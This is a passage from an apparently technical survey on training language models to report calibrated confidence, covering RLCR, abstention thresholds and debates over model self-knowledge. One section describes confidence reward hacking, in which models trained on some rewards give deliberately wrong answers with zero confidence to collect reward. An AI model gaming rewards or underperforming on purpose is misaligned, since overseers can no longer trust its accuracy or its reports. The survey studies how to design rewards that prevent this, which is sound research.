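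Their model writes an answer and then "Confidence:", and the next token should be a whole number from 0 to 100. The training method takes the model's logits for those 101 tokens and applies softmax to them alone, which gives a probability $\pi_i$ that the model will write the number $i$. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss, which Li and colleagues call the tokenized Brier score, is

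$$L = \sum_{i=0}^{100} \pi_i \left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

This loss is the Brier score the model would get on average if it drew its confidence at random from its own distribution. Suppose it would write "90" with probability 0.6 and "50" with probability 0.4. If the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.586. If the answer is right, the loss is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.106. Because the loss uses the probabilities of all the numbers, ordinary fine-tuning can lower it without drawing a number and scoring the result.

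The identity for the Brier score shows where the minimum lies. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected loss is

$$\sum_i \pi_i \left[\left(\frac{i}{100}-p\right)^2 + p(1-p)\right] = p(1-p) + \sum_i \pi_i \left(\frac{i}{100}-p\right)^2$$

The first term doesn't depend on what the model writes. The second is a weighted average of squared distances from $p$, which is smallest when all the weight is on the smallest distance. The model therefore minimises its loss by always writing the percentage closest to $p$, which is 67 if $p$ is 0.667. Here $p$ is the share of right answers among all the cases that the network can't tell apart. The loss doesn't determine which information the network uses to distinguish cases.

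Li and colleagues trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights on HotpotQA, the source of the two-paragraph questions above, and tested them on HotpotQA and four other datasets. Llama-3.1-8B's ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.48 to 0.04. Averaged over all five datasets, its ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.11 and its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.67. Qwen2.5-7B improved less, and its ECE on HotpotQA was still 0.42 after training. Training needed only 2,000 graded answers and took four minutes on four GPUs.

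The effect also carried over to ways of expressing confidence that the training had not used. When the researchers asked the trained Llama model for "high", "medium" or "low" instead of a number, its average AUROC was 0.65, against 0.57 for the untrained model. They also asked it to express uncertainty in ordinary sentences and had OpenAI's GPT-4o convert phrases like "I'm fairly certain" into percentages. These percentages had an average AUROC of 0.68.

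One of their experiments bears on whether such training teaches a model to read its own state. They trained Llama to predict whether GPT-4o's answers were right, and compared its estimates with GPT-4o's own stated confidence. Llama had better average ECE (0.097 against 0.164) and AUROC (0.628 against 0.595), though it had no access to GPT-4o's hidden states. GPT-4o had no comparable training, so this isn't a fair test of self-knowledge, but it shows that a model's confidence in another model's answers can be more useful than the other model's own untrained estimate.

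### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

ConfTuner adjusts the confidence that follows an answer. Models that reason at length before answering usually go through reinforcement learning, which samples several responses to each question, scores them with a program, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess scores as high as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance scores 0.

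Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier score to this reward and called the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of what might be wrong, and states a confidence $q$. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Suppose the model has settled on an answer that is right with probability $p$. On average the first term is worth $p$. The second costs $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, by the same identity as before. So the expected reward is

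$$E[R] = p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

If $p$ is 0.7, a model earns 0.49 on average by stating 0.7, and 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.40 by stating 1. The second figure also follows directly from the rewards, since a model that states 1 earns 1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, which averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

Under RLCR, a model that states its true probability of being right, $p$, gets an expected reward of $p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the reward also favours the answer most likely to be right. The Brier score alone does not, because a model can score perfectly by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Under RLCR that answer gets 0, while an answer with a 30% chance of being right, given with 30% confidence, gets 0.09 on average.

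Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and the researchers had removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed to answer it, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They compared RLCR with the usual reward for correctness alone, and with three ways of getting a confidence from the model trained on that reward. The last three columns are averages over six datasets not used in training.

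| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other datasets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, answer-token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Correctness reward, probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Correctness reward, second fine-tuned model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
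| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on HotpotQA and made the stated confidence much better calibrated. Its Brier score improved less than the drop in ECE suggests. It scored 0.21 on HotpotQA, where always stating a confidence equal to its accuracy would score 0.235. RLCR's clearest advantage was on unfamiliar datasets, where it separated right answers from wrong ones better than any alternative, but its ECE of 0.21 there was still poor.

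RLCR did less well on maths. It reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, but the second fine-tuned model had the same ECE and a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). RLCR caught up in AUROC only after a warm-up on 500 analyses written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. That version's accuracy on other kinds of question was 43.8%, against 50.9% for plain RLCR. Damani and colleagues found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put a seemingly random number in the answer field. Instructing it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

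An average ECE can also make a model that always states high confidence look better calibrated than it is. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, all the methods were right about 90% of the time, so the model trained only for correctness looked well calibrated.

Damani and colleagues also tested whether the written analysis helped. Without it, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09 instead of 0.03. Asking the correctness-trained model for an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward accounted for most of the improvement in calibration. The researchers then trained classifiers to predict correctness from the text of the responses, with the stated confidence removed. Classifiers with 0.5 or 1.5 billion weights predicted better when the responses contained an analysis. The analysis made little difference to a classifier with 7 billion weights, which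 suggests that a capable classifier can find most of the relevant evidence in the solution itself.

The confidence depended on the solution as well as on the question. It varied more across 16 sampled solutions to one question than across 16 sampled analyses of a single solution. On HotpotQA, the confidence given to the different answers to one question added up to about 1, as it should when only one of them can be right. A model that had learned only how hard each question is would not be expected to vary its confidence across answers to the same question. However, another model that read the same solutions might vary its confidence in the same way.

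### When a wrong answer pays better

RLCR's guarantee depends on the size and shape of the penalty. Suppose that the reward uses the log loss in place of the Brier score. A right answer then earns $1 + \ln q$ and a wrong one earns $\ln(1-q)$. An honest model whose answer has a 30% chance of being right expects

$$0.3 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.7 \ln 0.7 = 0.30 - 0.36 - 0.25 = -0.31$$

A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets a reward of $\ln 1 = 0$, the maximum, so the model does better by not trying to answer correctly. The log loss is a proper scoring rule, so for a given answer the model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true confidence, but a better answer doesn't necessarily get a higher reward.

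The table gives the expected reward for stating an honest confidence under four schemes. Under all four, a deliberate mistake with a confidence of 0 gets a reward of 0, so making one gets a higher reward wherever the entry is negative.

| Chance of being right | Brier penalty alone | Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | Correctness and twice the Brier penalty | Correctness and log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
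| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 0.5 with a doubled Brier penalty, or above about 0.65 with the log loss.

Damani and colleagues saw this failure in a toy task. The model saw at most five picks by a random process and had to guess which of five options it would pick next. It could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. With the log loss, it learned to give the invalid answer almost every time, so its accuracy was 0 and its calibration was perfect. With the Brier score, it was right 34% of the time. When they trained on HotpotQA questions with the Brier penalty alone, accuracy also fell to 0. But with correctness plus log loss, accuracy on those questions was 59.5%,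 compared with 62.1% for RLCR, and they found no sign of deliberate mistakes.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, did find it on practical datasets, and they call it confidence reward hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-3B under many reward schemes and split the test questions by difficulty. They modified one dataset, HotpotQA, by removing two source paragraphs at random, so some questions lost evidence they needed. The table gives accuracy on that dataset.

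| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if it stopped trying to answer questions it was likely to get wrong. Some of its responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult maths problems, both the log loss and the doubled Brier penalty cut accuracy from between 39% and 53%, depending on difficulty, to almost zero.

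The damage did not appear everywhere the arithmetic allows it. On BigMath, an easier set of maths problems, the doubled penalty lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point at every difficulty level, even on the hard problems, of which the model solved only a third. Tan and colleagues do not settle what determines whether hacking occurs. Their results may help explain why Damani and colleagues missed it on HotpotQA. Hacking lowers accuracy most on hard questions, and the test questions there all came with the paragraphs needed to answer them. Damani and colleagues also used a larger model, with 7 billion weights instead of 3 billion.

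A simple test shows whether a reward avoids this problem. Suppose a right answer with stated confidence $q$ earns $f(q)$ and a wrong one earns $g(q)$. If a model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right, $p$, then that expected reward changes with $p$ at a rate of $f(p) - g(p)$. More confidence should earn more when the answer is right and less when it is wrong, so this difference is smallest at $p = 0$. The reward is therefore safe if, at a stated confidence of 0, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR passes because both earn 0. The doubled penalty fails because the right answer earns −1 and the wrong one 0, and the log loss fails because the right answer's reward falls without limit as the stated confidence approaches 0.

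The log loss is usable if its size is limited. Tan and colleagues gave it a much smaller weight, about 0.19, at which a deliberate mistake earns more reward than trying to answer correctly only when the chance of success is below about 1 in 75. Accuracy then stayed close to that of training on correctness alone.

They also designed safe rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and the trained models mostly leaned in the intended direction. But a reward that gives no incentive to fail can still be difficult to learn from. The most cautious reward in their range passes the test above, yet on DeepMath-103K it reduced accuracy on easy problems from 53% to 33%.

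### "I don't know" as a threshold

Training a model to say "I don't know" seems like a different task, but it relies on the same estimate. Wu and colleagues start from a scoring system that a user could choose. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Answering is worthwhile if

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

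which simplifies to $p > t$. With a threshold of 0.5, a mistake costs one point, and a model with a 60% chance of being right should answer. With a threshold of 0.8, a mistake costs four points, and the same model should say it doesn't know.

Wu and colleagues first put the threshold in the prompt and varied it during training, but the model refused about as often whatever the threshold. It refused too often even when the prompt set the penalty for mistakes to zero.

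They then had the model state a confidence $q$ and applied the threshold afterwards. A user with threshold $t$ sees the answer if $q$ is at least $t$, and otherwise sees "I don't know". For the training reward, they averaged the score over all thresholds. To keep the penalty finite as $t$ approaches 1, they used an equivalent scale in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" $2t - 1$. If every threshold is equally likely, a right answer earns

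$$\int_0^q 1\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = q + (q - q^2) = 1 - (1-q)^2$$

and a wrong one earns $-q + (q - q^2) = -q^2$. This is exactly the RLCR reward. A model trained with RLCR is therefore learning when to abstain for every possible threshold at once, and a user can change the threshold without retraining anything. Tan and colleagues proved a more general version. Giving some thresholds more weight than others produces further safe rewards, and apart from added constants there are no other safe ones.

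Training with a single fixed reward for abstaining teaches a model less. Damani and colleagues gave a model 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. A model can maximise this reward by learning only whether its chance of being right is above one half. When they asked the model trained this way for confidence scores on HotpotQA, its ECE was 0.31 and its AUROC was 0.61, compared with 0.03 and 0.69 for RLCR.

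Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on competition maths with the averaged reward. Its accuracy on BeyondAIME was 39.5%, slightly above the 36.1% of the same model trained only for correctness. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.786 to 0.902, and its Brier score fell from 0.518 to 0.161. Stating the same confidence on every problem would score 0.239 at best, so the trained model did better than a constant guess, although BeyondAIME has only 100 problems.

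Their other estimator was the critic, a second network that their reinforcement learning algorithm trains to predict the reward a response will receive. If the reward is for correctness, the critic is in effect a confidence head, and the model doesn't need to state its confidence in words. On BeyondAIME, the critic's estimate at the last token had an AUROC of 0.881 and a Brier score of 0.141, which was better than the stated confidence's Brier score.

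Wu and colleagues tested the maths-trained models on SimpleQA without further training and concluded that a model can learn calibration independently of factual knowledge. The AUROC of the stated confidence rose from 0.561 to 0.704, but the Brier score was 0.341. The model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, so always stating 6% would have given a better score of about 0.055. Some ability to rank answers by how likely they were to be right seems to have carried over, but the model was still far too confident.

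### Confidence in the steps and the reasoning

A single confidence for a long solution doesn't show the reader which part to doubt. Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B to state its confidence in each step of its final solution. They had grades only for final answers, so they combined the step confidences into one number and applied the same reward to that number. Multiplying the confidences led to overconfident steps. For example, ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, which is a sensible confidence for a wrong solution, even though each step looks fairly safe.

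Taking the lowest confidence among the steps worked better than multiplying the confidences, because the model could lower its overall confidence only by singling out a doubtful step. When GPT-5 graded the steps, the AUROC of their confidences was 0.788, compared with 0.741 for multiplication and 0.617 before training. The Brier score was 0.251, about what a constant guess of 50% would get, so the confidences were more useful for finding weak steps than as probabilities.

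In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) had the model state two confidences, one in its answer ($q$) and one in its reasoning ($r$). They subtracted an extra penalty from the RLCR reward. For a right answer the penalty is $\lambda_1 (q - r)^2$, which discourages confidence in an answer that the reasoning doesn't support. For a wrong answer it is $\lambda_2 r^2$. Here $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights.

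This changes the most profitable confidence. If both weights equal $\lambda$, the best choice of $r$ is $pq$, and substituting it into the expected reward gives a best answer confidence of

$$q = \frac{p}{1 + \lambda p(1-p)}$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and a true chance of 0.7 of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating 0.58, so the reward is no longer a proper scoring rule for the answer confidence. Giving the most likely answer still maximizes expected reward, so there is no incentive to make deliberate mistakes. The built-in underconfidence may be useful in practice because models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar questions.

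The reported gains over RLCR are modest and fit this explanation. Lee and Lee trained Qwen3-8B on maths and tested it on six datasets outside maths. RL-ARC's average ECE was 0.17, against 0.22 for RLCR, and its AUROC was 0.69, against 0.66. Its accuracy was also slightly higher. For Qwen2.5-7B, ECE on those datasets fell from 0.20 to 0.16, but AUROC was 0.54 with either method, barely above chance. On maths, which Qwen2.5-7B was trained on, RL-ARC's AUROC was 0.60, while a separate estimator trained to judge the model's responses reached 0.72.

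## Three views of what the training teaches

Training improves confidence heads, probes and stated confidence, at least on questions like those in the training data, but the improvement does not show what these estimators learned. Some researchers think the training gives access to a model's knowledge of itself. Others think it teaches a general skill of judging questions and answers, which any capable model could learn. A third view is that estimators read a real internal state, but a narrow one that matters only for some kinds of question.

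### What a good score leaves open

Most of this training uses a proper scoring rule, which rewards an estimator for reporting the true success rate among the cases it can't tell apart. The score doesn't depend on what the estimator uses to tell cases apart.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 easy questions and 1,000 hard ones, getting 900 of the easy ones and 300 of the hard ones right. A head that can only distinguish easy questions from hard ones predicts 0.9 for every easy question and 0.3 for every hard one. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. Its Brier score is 0.15, against 0.24 for always guessing the model's average accuracy of 60%, and its AUROC is 0.81.

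Now suppose a second model also gets 900 easy questions and 300 hard ones right, but a different 900 and a different 300. The same head is perfectly calibrated for the second model too, with no further training. When one model gets a question right and the other gets it wrong, the head gives both the same probability, so it has no information particular to either model.

A head that reads the model's internal state could get exactly the same scores. Suppose it can't judge difficulty, but it detects an internal signal that is present on 1,000 of the questions and absent on the other 1,000. The model gets 900 right when the signal is present and 300 right when it is absent. This head also gives 0.9 to the questions with the signal and 0.3 to the rest. Its ECE, Brier score and AUROC are identical to the first head's, so these results can't distinguish the two.

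The reason is clear when the Brier score is split into parts. Suppose a head gives the forecast $p_k$ to a share $w_k$ of the questions, the model gets a fraction $o_k$ of those right, and its overall accuracy is $a$. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k w_k (p_k - o_k)^2 - \sum_k w_k (o_k - a)^2 + a(1-a)$$

The first sum is the calibration error, which forecasters call reliability. The second, called resolution, measures how far the groups' success rates differ from the average. Both heads have a reliability term of 0 and a resolution of 0.09, which gives 0 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.15. Every strictly proper score for yes-or-no outcomes splits in a similar way, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended the result to outcomes with more than two possible values. Any information that sorts questions into groups with different success rates increases resolution,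 whether it is about the question or the model.

Training would favour self-knowledge if a head could get it, because more information allows better forecasts. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) proves that adding information improves the expected score of the best possible forecast whenever it changes that forecast. Suppose the first head could also detect, on hard questions, whether the model had found the relevant fact. If the model is right on 225 of the 250 hard questions where it found the fact and on 75 of the other 750, the head's Brier score falls from 0.15 to 0.09.

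But the proof concerns the best possible forecast, and a head trained on a few thousand grades may never reach it. An internal signal also can't improve the forecast if it adds no information beyond the question's difficulty.

In real models, the two sources of information overlap. Bao and colleagues measured how consistently a model answered when they reworded a problem. The less consistent the model was, the more of the other models tended to fail on that problem, even among problems the model had solved. For example, Qwen3-8B solved the problem that three quarters of the reference models missed, but over seven rewordings it gave the right answer twice, the same wrong answer three times and no valid answer twice. A head that reads a model's own uncertainty therefore also measures, to some extent, how hard the question is for other models.

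### Self-knowledge

Kadavath and colleagues wanted P(IK) to capture what a model knows about itself. They reasoned that P(IK), unlike P(True), is "really a question about the model", because different models know the answers to different questions. The head might instead learn how difficult questions are in general, and they said their experiments only partially addressed this possibility. They described the results of a comparison between two models as mixed but encouraging.

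The best argument for their hope is that the labels differ between models. Two models with different pretraining data learn different facts, so a head would need information about a particular model to predict its results perfectly. The head is also attached to the network that will produce the answer, so it should have easier access to that information than an outside predictor.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) proposed that this could work through self-simulation. A model asked about its own behaviour may first work out internally what it would do, then compute a property of that behaviour. To report its confidence, the model would compute its probabilities over possible answers and, if one of them had 80%, report 80% confidence before writing any answer. They present this as a hypothesis, and their experiments used simple hypothetical questions, such as what the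 second character of a response would be.

They define introspection as access to facts about oneself that can't be derived from training data. A model M1 introspects on a fact if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data, does not. For example, a model might correctly report that it is bad at three-digit multiplication. This could be introspection, but it probably isn't if the model's training included many corrections of its multiplication, because another model could have drawn the same conclusion from them.

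Binder and colleagues describe two results that would be evidence of introspection in models trained to predict their own correctness:

- **Transfer to new questions.** The features that make trivia questions hard, such as obscure names, are unlikely to be the features that make coding problems hard. If training on trivia also improves confidence estimates on code, the model has probably learned something more general than a list of warning signs.
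- **A disadvantage for other models.** If M2 trains on the same record of M1's results and still predicts them less well than M1 does, then M1 has information that was not in the record.

The second result would be much stronger evidence than the first. Transfer between subjects would rule out memorised surface features. But it could not show that the model was using information about itself, because some warning signs also carry over between subjects, and so would a general ability to judge how difficult a task is.

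The main weakness of the self-knowledge view is that correctness is only partly a fact about the model. Binder and colleagues point out, also in a footnote, that it depends on the objective truth, which the model can't access directly. The chance of a right answer to a question is

$$P(\text{right}) = \sum_a P(\text{the model answers } a) \times P(a \text{ is true})$$

Self-simulation could provide the first factor. The second is about the world.

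Suppose a model, asked for the capital of Australia, answers "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30% of the time. Given these figures, someone who knows the capital would put the model's chance of being right at 0.7. If the model has no other evidence and treats its 70–30 split as the probability that each answer is true, it gets 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, which is also the chance that two of its answers agree. A model that says "Sydney" 95% of the time and "Canberra" 5% of the time would get 0.905 by the same method, but its true success rate is 5%. So even a model that could simulate itself perfectly would be most confident in its most consistent mistakes. Correctness labels can correct some of this, because they record where the model's answers were wrong.

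### The criterion of privileged access

Whether a model has self-knowledge also depends on what counts as access to its own state. Comşa and Shanahan define introspection loosely, so that a model introspects whenever an internal state causes it to describe that state accurately. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample in which an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person correctly says that they have a fever, and the fever caused the report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer.

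Song and colleagues propose a stricter criterion. Under their definition, a process counts as introspection if it gives information about the AI's internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. The process doesn't have to be perfectly reliable. The comparison with a third party matters to them because developers would learn nothing extra by asking the model if an external evaluator could do equally well with the same computation.

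The condition on computation determines which comparisons are fair. A P(IK) head needs one pass through the question, so it should be compared with an estimator built on another model that reads the same question and uses about as much computation. Drawing 20 answers from the model and checking how often they agree may predict better, but it takes far more computation, so it doesn't count against privileged access. Neither does a better prediction from a judge ten times the model's size. Binder and colleagues' definition is harder to satisfy, because M2 is supposed to be the stronger model. A small model that predicts itself better than other small models do, but worse than a large one does, would meet Song and colleagues' definition but not Binder and colleagues'.

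Researchers who fit a probe to a model's hidden states are a third party, reading the model from the outside. If the probe beats every estimator built on other models, the hidden states contain information about this model that those estimators lack. That doesn't show the model can use this information, for example to state its confidence or decide whether to answer.

### A general skill of judging questions and answers

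An estimator that sees both the question and the answer estimates the probability that the answer is correct given that text, and this task is the same whichever model wrote the answer. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, argue that there is no obvious reason why the model that produced an answer should be better at judging it. A model with more knowledge of the subject should be better, even when another model wrote the answer.

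Some researchers compare confidence estimation with forecasting. Human forecasters improve by recording their predictions and checking them against what happened, but a language model has no such record of its past answers. They argue that training on graded answers provides one, and that another model can learn from it as well as the model that gave the answers. Their strongest evidence is that a single model trained on the graded answers of eight models predicted whether each model's answers were correct better than an estimator trained only on that model's answers. They conclude that reliable confidence estimation is a skill that works across models and does not rely on introspection.

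Xiao and colleagues identify three things that the estimator can learn from:

| Source of information | Example | Does it concern the model that answered? |
|---|---|---|
| How the answer is phrased | "I believe the answer is 4" instead of "4" | Partly, since models hedge in different ways |
| Knowledge of the subject | The estimator can tell that 4 is wrong | No |
| Past results on similar questions | The model often fails at this kind of problem | Yes, but anyone with the record can learn it |

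The last row means that, under the general-skill view, an estimator can learn not only which items are difficult but also that a particular model is weak at law, as a teacher learns which pupils struggle with fractions. An estimate can therefore be specific to a model without any privileged access. To refute the general-skill view, one would need to show that the estimator has information about the model that is missing from the model's record.

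Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, reached a similar conclusion about confidence in words. They asked 20 frontier models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, and analysed which models said yes to which questions. On questions about facts, the pattern was close to what one would see if all the models placed the questions on one shared scale of difficulty and differed only in how cautious they were. In simplified form, model $i$ says yes to question $j$ if

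$$s_j > \tau_i$$

where $s_j$ is how easy the question seems, which is the same for every model, and $\tau_i$ is the model's own threshold. If this were exactly true, a bolder model would say yes to every question that a more cautious model said yes to, and to some others. A bolder model's yes where a cautious one says no would then show only that it has a lower threshold. It would not show that the bolder model is better at that question.

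Moran and Whiting were looking for what they call individuated metacognition, a model's capacity to assess its own ability on each question. The assessment must be specific to that model, going beyond any signal it shares with other models, and the model must make it without exercising the ability. The last condition excludes reasoning models that solved a maths problem in their written reasoning and then reported that they could solve it. Self-simulation is harder to classify, because the network would work out its answer without writing anything down. Binder and colleagues would count this as introspection, but it's less clear whether Moran and Whiting would.

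Researchers have also tested whether models predict other aspects of their behaviour better than outsiders do, with mixed results. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), an outside model predicted another model's behaviour better than that model did itself when both had the same record of its behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) compared two models trained on claims about their own behaviour with other models trained on the same claims about those two, and found no advantage for self-prediction. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers help to predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models that gave the same answers. Binder and colleagues also found an advantage for self-prediction on their simple hypothetical questions. None of these experiments tested whether a model can predict its own correctness,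 so they are at most indirect evidence here.

The general-skill view does not easily explain why the skill transfers poorly. A general ability to judge answers should work on both new questions and new models. Xiao and colleagues' estimator was well calibrated on answers from models it had not seen in training. But when they trained it on exam questions and tested it on trivia, it was poorly calibrated until they adjusted its scores using some graded trivia answers. It still ranked the trivia answers well, so the main problem was in converting scores into probabilities. Its accuracy also fell when they removed the name of the model that had answered, which suggests that part of what it learned was specific to each model.

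Moran and Whiting's evidence has a different limitation, because they did not train the models to estimate their confidence. They asked for one yes or no per question, and on three of the six benchmarks a simple classifier that read the models' reasoning about their confidence predicted correctness better than the models' yes-or-no judgements did. The reasoning contained useful information that those judgements did not reflect, and training might teach a model to use it. The shared scale also predicted performance poorly on the questions that divided the models, so much of what the models shared may have been a mistaken idea of which questions are hard.

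### One narrow state: whether the model recalled the fact

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that comparisons like Xiao and colleagues' can miss real self-knowledge. They describe a model's hidden state for a question as a combination of two parts:

$$\mathbf{h} \approx \mathbf{z}_{\text{public}} \oplus \mathbf{z}_{\text{private}}$$

The public part represents features of the question that any model can detect, such as its subject and the kinds of people or places it mentions. The private part represents what is happening inside this model, such as whether it has retrieved a fact from memory. Only the private part could give privileged access.

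Comparing probes across models is difficult because models tend to get the same questions right or wrong, about four times out of five in the factual tests. Suppose Llama has a private signal that shows whether it has recalled a fact. A probe on Llama's hidden states can use that signal to predict whether Qwen will be right, because Qwen usually recalls the fact when Llama does. The Llama probe may then match a probe on Qwen's own hidden states, even if Qwen also has a private signal. Equal scores on a whole test set would be expected if neither model had private information, but could also occur if both did.

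To separate these cases, Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, where Llama's success no longer indicates Qwen's. Within this set, a model's own hidden states were better than another model's at predicting its correctness on factual questions, but not on maths problems.

A plausible explanation for this difference is that recalling who directed a film depends on what the model retained from pretraining, which the question doesn't reveal. Solving an equation seems to depend more on the structure of the problem, which is available to every model. In terms of scoring rules, a model's private state would then add information about whether it will be right on factual questions, but none on maths questions beyond what is already public.

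This view is attractive because it explains both why Xiao and colleagues found little advantage on ordinary test sets and why Kadavath and colleagues saw some sign of self-knowledge on questions where two models differed. It also partly fits the general-skill view, since an estimator would still need to judge difficulty in maths and to use knowledge of the subject once it had seen an answer.

The evidence for this view is still thin. The advantages that Ashuach and colleagues found were small, and most of their models had between 7 and 9 billion weights. Their probes are also correlational, so they can show that hidden states differ when the model will be right, but not that recall causes the difference.

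Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, suggest another state that the estimators may be detecting. They trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. On questions close to the training data, the models' predicted confidence followed their true accuracy. On more distant subjects, it followed output consistency, which is how strongly the model favours one option over the others, whether or not that option is right. The models learned to track consistency early in training, and this ability carried over to new datasets. They learned to track accuracy later, and that ability did not carry over.

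Consistency is a property of the particular model, so a head that measures it is measuring something internal. But a model can be consistent without knowing the answer. Consistency is close to the estimate of 0.905 for the model that nearly always says "Sydney", and like that estimate, it can be high when the answer is wrong. On the Volvo B58 question, a head that measured only how firmly Gemma favoured one answer would be fairly confident in "BMW", which is wrong. A head that detected recall could also be confident in a wrong answer if recalling a false fact looked the same inside the network as recalling a true one.

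Yax and colleagues' results also complicate the use of transfer as evidence for self-knowledge. The signal that transferred in their experiments came from the model's own state, as Binder and colleagues would expect, but it reflected how settled the model was on an answer, and only indirectly whether the answer was right. The signal that followed accuracy more closely did not transfer far from the training data, and near that data an estimator could have learned from past results which kinds of question the model gets wrong.

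### What each view predicts

Each of the three views could be right about a different kind of estimator or a different subject. They give different answers to four testable questions, and the table shows the results to expect if each view were the whole explanation.

Kadavath and colleagues found that P(IK) rises when the prompt includes a Wikipedia article relevant to the question. This result fits all three views, because any model can detect from the prompt that the article makes the question easier. A better test is to change the model's weights so that it learns or forgets a fact, because the prompt then stays the same.

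| Question | Self-knowledge | General skill | Narrow internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a model predict its own correctness better than another model can? | Yes, in every subject, even when the other model has the same record of its results | No. The model with more knowledge of the subject predicts better, whoever wrote the answer | Only on factual questions, and mostly on those where the two models' results differ |
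| How much can be predicted from the question alone? | Only part. The model's own state adds a lot | Nearly everything that anyone can predict before there is an answer | Nearly everything in maths, but less on factual questions |
| Does the estimate follow the model's knowledge when that changes? | Yes, without new training of the estimator | No, unless the change shows in the text or the estimator trains on new grades | Yes, when the model gains or loses the ability to recall a fact, but it may also rise when the model learns a false one |
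| Which internal state is read, and does the model use it? | A state that represents the model's own chance of being right, which the model can also use when it speaks or abstains | Features of the question and answer that other models represent too | How well the model recalled a fact, or how strongly it favours one answer. The model may not use this when it states its confidence |

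## Does a model predict its own correctness better than another model can?

Researchers test this by having model A answer a set of questions and grading its answers. They then build two predictors of whether A's answers are right, one on A's network and one on the network of another model, B. Both predictors train on the same questions and grades, so any information that only the first can use must come from A's network. The self-prediction advantage is the first predictor's score minus the second's.

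One such comparison can mislead, because B might just be a better network to build predictors on. It helps to run the test the other way round as well, with B's results as the target. Suppose that a predictor's score is the sum of the quality of its network ($q$), how predictable the target model is ($e$), and a bonus $d$ when the two are the same model. Writing $S_{B \to A}$ for the score of a predictor built on B that predicts A's results,

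$$S_{A \to A} = q_A + e_A + d \qquad S_{B \to A} = q_B + e_A$$

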